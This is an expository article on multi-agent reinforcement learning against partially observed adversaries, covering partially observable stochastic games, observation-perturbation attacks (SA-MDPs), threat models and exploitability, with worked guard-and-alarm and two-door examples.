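# Learning safe behaviour against partially observed adversaries in multi-agent reinforcement learning

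## Adversaries that cannot be fully seen, and the models that describe them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends it to several agents in one environment, sometimes with opposed aims. One problem in this field is how to train an agent or team of agents to limit the damage an opponent can do when the opponent's position, actions, identity or aims are partly hidden. The side being trained is the defender, and the opponent is the attacker, or adversary.

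Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015), in *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, describe a simple case. A guard patrols a site modelled as a graph of places joined by corridors, making one move per turn. Some places are targets, each with a value and a penetration time, which is the number of turns an intruder needs to complete an attack there. The intruder watches the guard and chooses when to attack. The guard never sees the intruder's moves and has only an alarm that does not give the exact location of an attack. For instance, a drone over a game reserve may spot a pickup truck in a forbidden area without revealing where the poachers are heading.

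Their numerical example has four equally valuable targets and five alarm signals. Four of the signals each correspond to one target and sound with probability 0.6 when the intruder attacks it. Every other pairing of signal and target has probability 0.1. The fifth signal is therefore equally likely to sound wherever the attack is, so the guard learns nothing about location from it.

The guard has to learn where to be before a signal sounds and where to run when one does, and the rule has to hold up against an intruder who has studied it. Basilico and colleagues prove that if the alarm never misses an attack and never sounds without one, the guard does best to wait at a well-chosen spot rather than patrol, so the first decision is easy. Responding to a signal is harder, because on an arbitrary graph no fast algorithm is likely to get arbitrarily close to the best response.

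### One agent

The vocabulary comes from the single-agent case. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. At each time step the agent picks an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. A *policy* is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing actions. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The usual goal is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted return,

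$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the episode stops after any given step.

The discount factor can change which policy is optimal. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover that must return to base. The steep route takes one step and is equally likely to end in a reward of +10 or a wreck with a reward of −10, so its expected value is 0. The long route gives a small negative reward each day and carries some risk of getting stuck, but usually ends at base. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the long route is worth 4.1 and is optimal, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ the distant +10 is discounted so heavily that the steep route becomes optimal. For a defender, the discount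 factor similarly determines how much a breach late in the episode matters.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) formalises this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the state, so its policy can ignore the past, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

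In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, often noisily, instead of the state itself. The guard would face a POMDP if the site had no intruder, only fires that broke out at random. The guard would hear imperfect alarms about fires that are hidden from view, and nobody would be setting those fires to thwart the guard.

A policy needs to take in the agent's *history*, the sequence of what it has observed and done, because the same observation can call for different actions depending on what came before. For example, silence a minute after an alarm calls for a different action than silence at the end of a quiet night. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that policies based only on the latest observation do well in some simpler problems but can be arbitrarily worse than policies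 that use histories. Since histories grow with every step, practitioners often use a recurrent neural network, which updates a compressed record of the history at each step. In a POMDP, a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state given the history, can also replace the full record.

### Several agents

A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, extends an MDP to several agents. The agents act simultaneously, the state transition depends on their joint action, and each agent has its own reward function. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. Every player sees the state and everyone's past actions, so the model doesn't fit most attackers of interest. It doesn't apply even if only the actions are hidden. Albrecht and colleagues give the examples of robot footballers who see the whole pitch but must infer from the ball's path what an opponent was trying to do, and of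 traders who see prices but not each other's orders.

The model that covers all of this is the *partially observable stochastic game* (POSG), also called a partially observable Markov game. Becker and Sunberg (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, build it from ten parts:

$$\left(\mathcal{N},\ \mathcal{S},\ b_0,\ \{\mathcal{A}^i\},\ \{\mathcal{O}^i\},\ \mathcal{T},\ \{\mathcal{Z}^i\},\ \{r^i\},\ D,\ \gamma\right).$$

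- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of players, such as one guard and one intruder.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. For the guard's problem, a state records where the guard is, which target is under attack, if any, and for how long.
- $b_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states.
- $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of actions open to player $i$. A joint action $a$ contains one action from each player.
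- $\mathcal{O}^i$ is the set of observations that player $i$ may receive.
- $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, now driven by the joint action.
- $\mathcal{Z}^i(o^i \mid s, a, s')$ is the probability that player $i$ observes $o^i$ when joint action $a$ takes the game from $s$ to $s'$. The guard's alarm table belongs here.
- $r^i(s, a)$ is player $i$'s reward.
- $D$ is the number of time steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

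A policy $\pi^i$ maps player $i$'s own history $h^i$ to a probability distribution over that player's actions. The history should include the player's past actions as well as its observations. A player with a deterministic policy could infer its past actions from its observations, but a player that randomises could not, and Amato points out that observation-only histories may then be insufficient. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes that whoever specifies the environment decides whether a player's observations also reveal anything about other players' actions.

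The earlier models are special cases of the POSG. With a single player, a POSG is a POMDP, and if every player observes the state and the joint action, it is a Markov game. In a one-sided POSG, only the defender's view is restricted.

If all players share one reward function, the POSG is a *decentralised POMDP* (Dec-POMDP). It describes, for example, a team of guards who share a goal but cannot pool what they see. Dec-POMDPs are hard to solve even though the agents cooperate. According to Amato, the time needed to find an optimal policy grows polynomially with problem size for a finite MDP, essentially exponentially for a POMDP, and essentially doubly exponentially for a Dec-POMDP. Amato estimates that one agent has roughly $|\mathcal{A}^i|^{|\mathcal{O}^i|^{D}}$ deterministic policies. With two actions, two observations and five steps, each guard has about 4.3 billion policies, and a pair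 of guards has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations.

A Dec-POMDP does at least always have an optimal joint policy without randomness. Add an attacker and that comfort goes.

### Best responses and equilibrium

In a POSG no policy is simply "optimal", because its return depends on what the other players do. Write $U^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$ for player $i$'s expected discounted return when $i$ plays $\pi^i$ and everyone else plays $\pi^{-i}$. A *best response* to $\pi^{-i}$ is a policy $\pi^i$ with

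$$U^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \ge U^i(\tilde{\pi}^i, \pi^{-i}) \quad \text{for every policy } \tilde{\pi}^i.$$

In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. A two-player game is *zero-sum* when $r^1 = -r^2$, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The guard's game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. After a capture, the guard receives 1 and the intruder receives 0. After a successful attack, the intruder receives the target's value and the guard receives 1 minus that value. The payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes them add up to 0.

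The alarm table is small enough to solve by hand after one simplification. Suppose that when a signal sounds, the guard has time to reach only one target. Let the guard run wherever the signal points, and pick a target at random on the uninformative signal. Then, whichever target the intruder attacks, the guard arrives in time with probability

$$0.6 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.625.$$

All four targets are equally good for the intruder, so choosing among them at random is a best response. The guard cannot beat 0.625 against an intruder who chooses at random, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

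Choosing at random helps the guard because no deterministic rule can guarantee a capture rate above 0.6, which is 0.025 less than the random choice guarantees. For example, if the guard always runs to the fourth target on the uninformative signal, the capture rate rises to 0.7 there but falls to 0.6 elsewhere, and an intruder who knows this avoids the fourth target. The 0.025 difference is an example of exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent gains over equilibrium play.

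Equilibria exist in a wide range of stochastic games. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Shapley gave the first existence proof for two-player zero-sum stochastic games, and that Fink later extended it to games with many players and arbitrary rewards. However, computing an equilibrium is in general intractable for POSGs.

### Why an attacker is not noise

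When a hidden attacker's policy never changes, a defender can treat the attacker as one more source of uncertainty, like a faulty sensor, and use a POMDP solver. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, study a network defender who sees only counts of security alerts and must decide when to act against a possible intrusion. They show that once the attacker's policy is fixed, finding the defender's best response is equivalent to solving a POMDP, because the attacker's choices become part of the environment's dynamics.

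The problem starts when the attacker can react. In the guard example, suppose that past records put 91% of attacks at the second target and 3% at each of the others. A signal pointing to the first target favours it over the second by 0.6 to 0.1, but the records favour the second by 0.91 to 0.03, so the second is still about five times as likely to be under attack. The second target also remains the most likely after any other signal. The best policy against this attacker is therefore to ignore the alarm and always run to the second target, which stops 91% of attacks, compared with 62.5% for following the alarm.

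If the "attacks" are fires and the second target has a bad boiler, that policy is right for as long as the boiler stays bad. But an intruder who notices the policy will attack somewhere else, and the guard's success rate will drop from 91% to zero even though the alarm hasn't changed. The guard who followed the signals will still stop 62.5% of attacks.

In symbols, the probability of the defender's next observation $o$, given the defender's history $h$ and action $a^{\text{def}}$, is

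$$\sum_{s,\,h^{\text{att}}} \Pr(s, h^{\text{att}} \mid h) \sum_{a^{\text{att}}} \pi^{\text{att}}(a^{\text{att}} \mid h^{\text{att}}) \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, \mathcal{Z}^{\text{def}}(o \mid s, a, s'),$$

where $a$ is the joint action $(a^{\text{def}}, a^{\text{att}})$. The functions $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{Z}$ describe the world and stay fixed, as they would in a POMDP. The attacker's policy $\pi^{\text{att}}$ sits between them. It appears openly in the middle sum and is buried in the first term as well, since where the attacker is now depends on how it has been playing. And $\pi^{\text{att}}$ may itself be a reaction to the defender's policy, in which case changing the defender changes the statistics of what the defender sees.

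Becker and Sunberg identify two problems with reusing POMDP methods. A defender cannot compute the probability of each hidden state from its own history without assuming a policy for the attacker, but finding suitable policies for both sides is the problem it is trying to solve. And since every POMDP has a deterministic optimal policy, a method that treats the game as a POMDP cannot find an equilibrium that requires randomising, such as the one where the guard's probability is 0.625.

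Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, turns the distinction between world and attacker into a theorem. Arora represents the way the defender's observations evolve by an operator $J$, and proves that it splits into two steps,

$$J = G \circ W.$$

The first step, $W$, uses only the world's transition and observation probabilities to list what would follow from each action the attacker might take. The second step, $G$, weights these outcomes by how likely the attacker is to take each action, given the defender's deployed policy. This split holds for any attacker response.

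What is learned from data about $W$, such as how often an alarm points to the wrong place, still holds when the attacker changes, but what is learned about $G$ covers only the defender policies that someone has tried. Drawing any conclusion about an untried policy requires an assumption about how attackers react, which is not needed when the hazard is a fire. Arora assumes that small changes in the defender's behaviour produce only small changes in the attacker's.

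Hammar and Stadler observed in 2023 that most earlier work on learned network defence had trained defenders against static attackers, and that little was known about how well those defenders would perform against an attacker that adapts.

### Training with more information than the defender will have

A deployed guard has only the alarm, but during training in a simulator the full state is available, including the intruder's position. The usual way to use this extra information is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach in cooperative multi-agent learning.

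In the most common form, each agent has two neural networks. The *actor* is the policy and takes only the agent's own observations or history as input. The *critic* estimates the return that will follow an action, and its inputs can include anything available in the simulator, such as the true state, all the agents' actions and other agents' policies. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the actor so that actions the critic rates highly become more likely. The critic is discarded at deployment because only the actor chooses actions.

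A second family of methods learns a value function for each agent and trains these functions by combining them into one value for the whole team. Each agent then acts using its own function. Amato, who surveys both families, notes that the general approach has never had a formal definition, and takes it to include any method that trains agents with information they will lack when they act.

A team could pool its observations during operation as well as training, but this takes reliable communication, and the number of joint actions and observations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Alternatively, each agent could learn entirely alone, which is the only option when no simulator or other central training phase is available. Amato considers central training with separate execution most natural for cooperative problems but usable in competitive ones, depending on what the trainer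 is assumed to observe.

Giving the critic the true state makes the defender's learning faster and steadier, but it does not make the simulated intruder any more like the real one. Suppose the signal for the first target sounds while the intruder is at the third. The critic will rate the run to the first target as a failure, but the actor cannot distinguish this episode from others with the same signal, so training pushes it towards whatever works best on average across all of them. If the simulated intruder picks targets at random, two thirds of those episodes are real attacks on the first target, and the guard learns to follow the signal. If the simulated intruder goes for the second target 91% of the time, the same algorithm and critic produce a guard who ignores the signal.

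## Deciding what the attacker may see, control and want

With the same algorithm and critic, the guard learned either to follow the alarm or to ignore it, depending only on the simulated intruder. So before training, the designer has to decide which intruders the guard should be ready for. This decision, called the *threat model*, specifies what the attacker can see and do, what it wants and how large its attack budget is. A guarantee holds only for attackers inside the threat model. A broader model covers more attackers, but the defender then gives up reward to protect itself against some that may not exist.

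### What the attacker sees

In *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability*, Horák discusses well-funded, often state-sponsored groups that break into a computer network and stay there, sometimes undetected for several years. Since the defender usually cannot tell what such a group has learned, Horák considers it sensible in critical settings to assume that the attacker sees everything.

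*Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) builds its model, the one-sided POSG, on this assumption. At each stage the attacker sees the state $s$ but the defender does not, and both choose an action at the same time. The game then moves to a new state $s'$ and produces an observation $o$ with probability $T(o, s' \mid s, a^{\text{def}}, a^{\text{att}})$. The defender receives only $o$, while the attacker learns everything that happened, including $o$ and the defender's action. Because the attacker never knows the defender's next move in advance, the guard still benefits from choosing at random on the uninformative signal.

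The assumption also makes the game much easier to analyse. In a general POSG the guard has to estimate where the intruder is, what the intruder believes about the guard, what the intruder believes the guard believes, and so on. Game theorists call this the problem of *nested beliefs*. In a one-sided POSG the intruder knows the state, so the guard doesn't have to model the intruder's uncertainty about it. The intruder can also work out the guard's belief, because it has seen everything the guard has seen and done. The solvers described later depend on this.

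A defender that holds against the all-seeing attacker also holds against one that sees less. Let $\Pi_{\text{all}}$ be the set of policies open to an attacker who sees everything, and $\Pi_{\text{part}}$ the set open to an attacker who sees only some of it. Whatever the second attacker can do, the first can do too, by ignoring the extra information. So $\Pi_{\text{all}}$ contains every policy in $\Pi_{\text{part}}$, and for any defender policy $\pi^{\text{def}}$,

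$$\min_{\pi^{\text{att}} \in \Pi_{\text{all}}} U^{\text{def}}(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}) \;\le\; \min_{\pi^{\text{att}} \in \Pi_{\text{part}}} U^{\text{def}}(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}).$$

The left side is what the defender can guarantee in the one-sided game, and a less informed attacker cannot lower it. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (Khakpour and Parker, 2022) uses the same fact for computer networks, where the defender might win by keeping the probability of a compromise below 0.1.

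The argument holds only if the attacker in the model minimises the defender's reward, as in a zero-sum game. If the model gives the attacker some other goal, its best response may not be the policy that hurts the defender most, and an attacker who knows less could do more harm by accident.

Assuming that the intruder sees everything can make the guard needlessly cautious. Suppose the guard has to leave the site's keys overnight, either in one of two identical lockers or in a strongbox in plain view. The intruder has time to force one locker, or can try the strongbox, which opens 70% of the time. An intruder who saw the keys go into a locker will always force the right one, so against an all-seeing intruder the strongbox is better, with a 30% chance that the keys survive. That 30% guarantee holds whatever the intruder saw, but if the intruder saw nothing, a locker chosen at random would have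 kept the keys safe 50% of the time, 20 percentage points more than the strongbox.

Horák concedes that in some games the only way to win is to exploit the attacker's uncertainty. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bošanský (2019) therefore limit what both players can see. Each player has a private state, but every observation is public, so each can work out what the other believes. In their patrolling game, the intruder sees the patroller only in certain places, which make up about two thirds of the site. In their laser tag game, neither player sees the other, but when the tagger fires, the evader sees the beam and can deduce where the tagger might be.

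These games are harder to solve. On a four-by-four laser-tag grid with three obstacles, the algorithm failed to reach the target precision within five hours on 16 of 20 layouts. The defender's guarantee is also more fragile because it depends on being right about what the attacker cannot see, so the locker gives no protection if the intruder was watching.

### What the attacker controls

So far the intruder has been a separate opponent whose moves change the state of the world. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from computer networks. An attacker spreads from machine to machine towards a target, and the defender places a decoy, or honeypot, on one connection at a time. The state is the set of machines the attacker holds. The defender learns only whether the attacker has touched the decoy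 or reached the target. Even a network of 20 machines has 262,145 states.

An attacker may instead take over a member of the defender's own team. The environment is still that of a Dec-POMDP, but the attacker chooses one member's actions, and the others may not know which member it controls. A bribed guard knows the patrol plan from the start and can also mislead colleagues who act on its reports. Guards who prepare for this cannot rely on each other as much, so they coordinate less well even when everyone is loyal.

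The attacker can also leave the world alone and falsify what the defender sees. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this from attacks in which another agent's actions change the environment, and only through it the victim's observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the standard model, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP). It adds one element to an ordinary MDP, a set $B(s)$ of states that the attacker may report when the true state is $s$. At each step:

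1. The world is in state $s$, which the attacker sees.
2. The attacker reports some $\tilde{s}$ from $B(s)$.
3. The defender acts on the report, choosing $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})$.
4. The world moves on according to the true state, with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$.

For example, $s$ could be the position of a car and $B(s)$ the set of positions within its GPS receiver's margin of error. A car that plans its route from the reported position may drive into a wall. Because the attacker chooses the observations, an ordinary POMDP does not fit this problem.

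Zhang and colleagues analyse attackers without memory, which always give the same false report in the same state, and defenders whose policies depend only on the latest report. Even so, the defender may need to randomise, and sometimes no policy is best from every starting state.

### Adding memory to observation attacks

A defender with memory could do better. If it remembers that a car was 200 metres away a second ago, it has reason to doubt a new reading that conflicts with this. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) allow both sides to use their full histories, but find that this does not restore a policy that is best from every starting state.

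Their proof uses a game with three states. Action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 in state $s_1$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 in states $s_2$ and $s_3$, and the wrong action gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a defender that always plays $a_1$ gets a return of 100 from $s_2$ or $s_3$, which is the maximum, but 0 from $s_1$. A defender that chooses its action by coin toss at every step gets an average return of 50 from any state. So a policy that is best from every starting state would have to get 100 from $s_3$ and at least 50 from $s_1$.

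To earn anything from $s_1$ when the attacker reports honestly, the defender must at some point try $a_2$ after seeing only reports of $s_1$. But an attacker who starts in $s_3$ is also allowed to report $s_1$ every time, and memory doesn't help the defender tell the two cases apart because their histories are identical. The defender will therefore sometimes play $a_2$ in $s_3$, where it earns nothing, and so earn less than 100.

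The defender has to choose a probability distribution over starting states. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, once this distribution is fixed, an equilibrium exists and the defender's equilibrium policies are exactly those with the best worst-case return.

To compute one, they recast the SA-MDP as a one-sided POSG. The two models almost match already, since the attacker knows the true state and the defender doesn't. The obstacle is timing. In an SA-MDP the defender acts after seeing the attacker's report, but in a one-sided POSG both move at once. They therefore split every step in two. In the first half the attacker picks a report from $B(s)$ while the defender can only pass. In the second half the defender acts on the report while the attacker can only pass. There are now twice as many steps, so the discount factor becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Dividing each reward by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ then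 makes the totals agree, because the reward from original step $t$ arrives at half-step $2t+1$:

$$(\sqrt{\gamma})^{2t+1} \cdot \frac{R(s^t, a^t)}{\sqrt{\gamma}} = \gamma^t R(s^t, a^t).$$

They prove that each policy in one game corresponds to exactly one in the other, with the same return. They also prove that a modified version of an existing solver for one-sided POSGs stops after finitely many rounds with a pair of policies from which neither side can gain more than a chosen $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

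These results cover every attacker that stays within $B(s)$, however it uses the past. They assume a zero-sum game with finitely many states, actions and observations, and the solver needs the transition probabilities, the sets $B(s)$ and the starting distribution. If the real GPS error can be larger than $B(s)$ allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

### What the attacker wants

The most pessimistic assumption about motive is that the attacker wants to minimise the defender's reward. This makes the game zero-sum and gives a lower bound on the defender's reward whatever the attacker's actual motive. For example, an intruder who wants publicity cannot push the guard's reward lower than an intruder trying to minimise it could.

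The weak point is "as far as reward is concerned". If the guard's reward counts only stolen goods, an intruder who photographs confidential papers and leaves does harm without touching the reward at all, and a guard with a perfect worst-case reward may never stop it. The remedy is to measure harm separately, as a safety cost $C$, and to require

$$C(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}) \le d$$

for every attacker in the threat model, where $d$ is the permitted limit. The attacker that raises $C$ most may behave quite differently from the one that lowers reward most, so the defender has two worst cases to prepare for. The designer also has to think of the harm in advance and write it down.

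When the attacker's aim is unknown, the designer can list the possibilities as types. In a *Bayesian game*, chance draws a type $\theta$ for each player from a known distribution $p$, and each player learns only its own. If only the attacker has a hidden type, the defender's expected return is

$$\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, U^{\text{def}}(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}_{\theta} \mid \theta).$$

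In a game with many steps, the attacker's type can be a part of the hidden state that stays fixed throughout the episode. A one-sided partially observable stochastic game (POSG) can then represent the type without any extension to the model.

Suppose a colleague radios the guard to say which target is under attack. A loyal colleague always names the right target, and a bribed one always names the wrong target. If the probability of a bribe is $p$, trusting the radio stops a fraction $1 - p$ of attacks, while ignoring it and following the alarm stops 0.625. Trusting the radio is better when $p$ is below 0.375, but the guard may have no good way to estimate $p$. To guarantee stopping 0.625 of attacks with either type of colleague, the guard has to ignore the radio, which lowers the fraction stopped from 1 to 0.625 when the colleague is loyal.

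An attacker's actions can also reveal its type. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study a variant in which the defender commits to a strategy that the attacker knows, and both sides see each other's actions at the end of every stage. An attacker who fully uses its private information reveals some of it, so at the equilibrium they analyse, the attacker accepts less now to gain more later. A bribed colleague might therefore report honestly for weeks, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems.

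### What the attacker may spend

Without limits on the attacker, the problem may have no useful solution. If $B(s)$ contained every state, the attacker could always send the same report, and the defender would have to act on reports that carry no information about the true state.

For a smaller $B(s)$, Zhang and colleagues bound the damage a memoryless attacker can do to a given policy. They compare the defender's action probabilities in a true state with those in each permitted false one, using the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The attacker can cost the defender at most $\alpha$ times the largest such distance, where

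$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. This supports training defenders to act similarly in similar-looking states, but as a guarantee it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, yet no policy could lose more than 200 times $R_{\max}$ in any case. The bound therefore tells the defender something new only when the distance is below about 0.01.

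For attacks from inside a team, the budget is the number of members the attacker may control. If at most two members of a team of ten are compromised, there are 56 possible sets of compromised members, including the empty set. With no limit there are 1,024, including the one where all ten are compromised and no loyal member is left to defend the team.

Giving the attacker memory can also hurt the defender, as Kaplowitz and colleagues show in a small game. The defender first chooses A, which leads to state $s_2$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, or B, which leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$. The attacker then reports either the true state or one permitted alternative, and the defender picks a final action to suit the state it thinks it is in. After A, the attacker wants to report $s_2$ as $s_3$. After B, it wants to report $s_1$ as $s_2$, which works best if it also reports $s_2$ truthfully. An attacker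 without memory needs a single rule for $s_2$, so it has to compromise, and the defender's expected value is 0.25. An attacker that remembers the defender's first move can use a different rule after each, which reduces the defender's value to 0 even though the defender may also use memory.

Memory can also help the defender. In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, Kaplowitz and colleagues computed a value of 0.857 with no attacker, 0.817 when both sides had memory and about 0.759 when neither did. From the usual start, the defender could play perfectly without looking at the screen, so they first added two starting positions similar enough for the attacker to make one look like the other. Allowing for memory makes games slow to solve, though. In their tests on random games, every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by roughly 20 to 30.

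An attacker may remember earlier episodes as well as events within the current one, and adapt to how the defender has been playing. This is a problem for a defender that is still learning.

The main threat models are as follows. They can be combined, for instance when a bribed guard also has an unknown aim.

| Threat model | Hidden from the defender | Fitting model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate opponent who sees everything | The opponent's position and moves | One-sided POSG | An attacker spreading through a network with honeypots |
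| Separate opponent who sees only part | The opponent's private state | POSG with public observations, or a general POSG if observations are private | An intruder who sees the patroller only at certain places |
| False observations | The true state | SA-MDP, recast as a one-sided POSG when the players have memory | A car with a manipulated GPS reading |
| Compromised team member | Which member the attacker controls | Dec-POMDP with hidden types | A bribed guard |
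| Harm that leaves reward intact | The attacker's moves and the harm under way | POSG with a separate safety cost | An intruder who photographs papers and takes nothing |
| Unknown aim | The attacker's type | Bayesian game, or a POSG with the type in the state | A colleague on the radio who may be loyal or bribed |

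## Defining safety against the worst attacker

Once a threat model defines which attackers to consider, the designer has to turn "safe against all of them" into a number that training can lower and a tester can check. Researchers use several such numbers, and the ranking of the same policies can depend on which one is used.

In a simple example game, an intruder secretly picks one of two doors to attack. The defender loses 1 if the intruder attacks door A while it is unguarded, and 2 if the intruder attacks door B while it is unguarded. The defender can guard only one door and has no sensor, so its policy is fully described by $q$, the probability of guarding B. An attack on A causes an expected loss of $q$, because A is unguarded whenever the defender guards B. An attack on B causes an expected loss of $2(1-q)$.

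### Worst-case loss and the value of the game

Write $L(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}})$ for the defender's expected loss, which is its expected return with the sign reversed. The worst-case loss of a defender policy is

$$\bar{L}(\pi^{\text{def}}) = \max_{\pi^{\text{att}} \in \Pi^{\text{att}}} L(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}),$$

where $\Pi^{\text{att}}$ is the set of attacker policies that the threat model allows. At the two doors this is the larger of $q$ and $2(1-q)$. The first rises with $q$ and the second falls, and they meet at $q = 2/3$, where the worst-case loss is 2/3. Every other $q$ gives a higher one.

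The intruder has a matching policy, which is to pick A with probability 2/3. Guarding A then costs $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2$ and guarding B costs $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1$, so the defender loses 2/3 either way. This shared figure is the *value* of the game:

$$v = \min_{\pi^{\text{def}}} \max_{\pi^{\text{att}}} L = \max_{\pi^{\text{att}}} \min_{\pi^{\text{def}}} L.$$

The two sides agree in any finite two-player zero-sum game whose players forget nothing, even when they have hidden information.

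Against an intruder who chooses a door by tossing a coin, the guard's expected loss is $1 - q/2$. Always guarding B gives a loss of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for the 2/3 mixture, so training against this intruder will push $q$ to 1. An intruder who then learns the policy will always use door A, and the loss rises to 1. Any fixed choice leaves one door unguarded, so the guard gains from randomising, as on the uninformative alarm signal.

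How long the defender has to keep randomising depends on whether it can find out what the opponent chose. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth nothing, and an opponent secretly fixes at the start which is which. If the agent must use the same probabilities on every visit, its best option is 50:50, which guarantees a return of about 2.37 when $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent with memory can pick at random once, see which state it reaches, and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees about 4.29. The intruder at the two doors can choose again every night, so learning one night's choice doesn't tell the guard which door to watch the next.

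Worst-case loss does not depend on how likely the worst attacker is. It can also be hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that if the opponent's options in different states can depend on each other in arbitrary ways, even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### Exploitability

The defender's exploitability is the part of its worst-case loss that a better policy could have avoided:

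$$\text{Expl}(\pi^{\text{def}}) = \bar{L}(\pi^{\text{def}}) - v.$$

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, written in terms of rewards. The 2/3 mixture has exploitability 0, and always guarding B has exploitability $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$.

The formula needs $v$, and finding $v$ is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. Many papers avoid the problem by adding the attacker's own shortfall, which makes $v$ cancel, and then averaging over the two players:

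$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max_{\tilde{\pi}^{\text{att}}} L(\pi^{\text{def}}, \tilde{\pi}^{\text{att}}) - \min_{\tilde{\pi}^{\text{def}}} L(\tilde{\pi}^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}})\right].$$

For a guard who is always at B and an intruder who tosses a coin, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) = 1/4$, which is the average of the defender's figure, 1/3, and the intruder's shortfall, 1/6. Anyone who will deploy only the defender needs the defender's figure.

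A good score against a strong opponent is poor evidence of low exploitability. Every guard loses exactly 2/3 against the optimal intruder, who picks A with probability 2/3, so a test against this intruder cannot distinguish the safe mixture from always guarding B. Timbers and colleagues found something similar in Leduc, a very small form of poker. A near-equilibrium player won 0.72 per game from an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A best response would have won about 2.39, slightly more than a best response could win from an agent playing at random. In games too large for an exact best response, testers train an attacker to estimate how much a best response would win.

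However, a policy with low exploitability can still lead to high harm, because $v$ itself may be bad. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed the values of several board games in which players cannot see each other's moves. In one of them, a three-by-three version of Hex, the first player wins every game at equilibrium, so the second player can have zero exploitability and still lose every time. They note that a player with zero exploitability at least ties on average if it plays each side half the time, but this doesn't apply to a guard, which never plays as the intruder.

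If the losses at both doors were a thousand times larger, the 2/3 mixture would still have exploitability 0, but its worst-case loss would be 667. More training cannot lower $v$, but changing the game by adding a second guard would lower it to 0.

Exploitability can also be too coarse when the outcome is all or nothing. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time.

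The other gap is harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose door A leads to confidential records as well as goods, so a break-in there causes a loss of 3, but the reward still counts it as 1. The 2/3 mixture still has a recorded exploitability of 0, but its true worst-case loss is $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$. With the correct figures, the defender would guard B with probability 2/5 and reduce its worst-case loss to 1.2.

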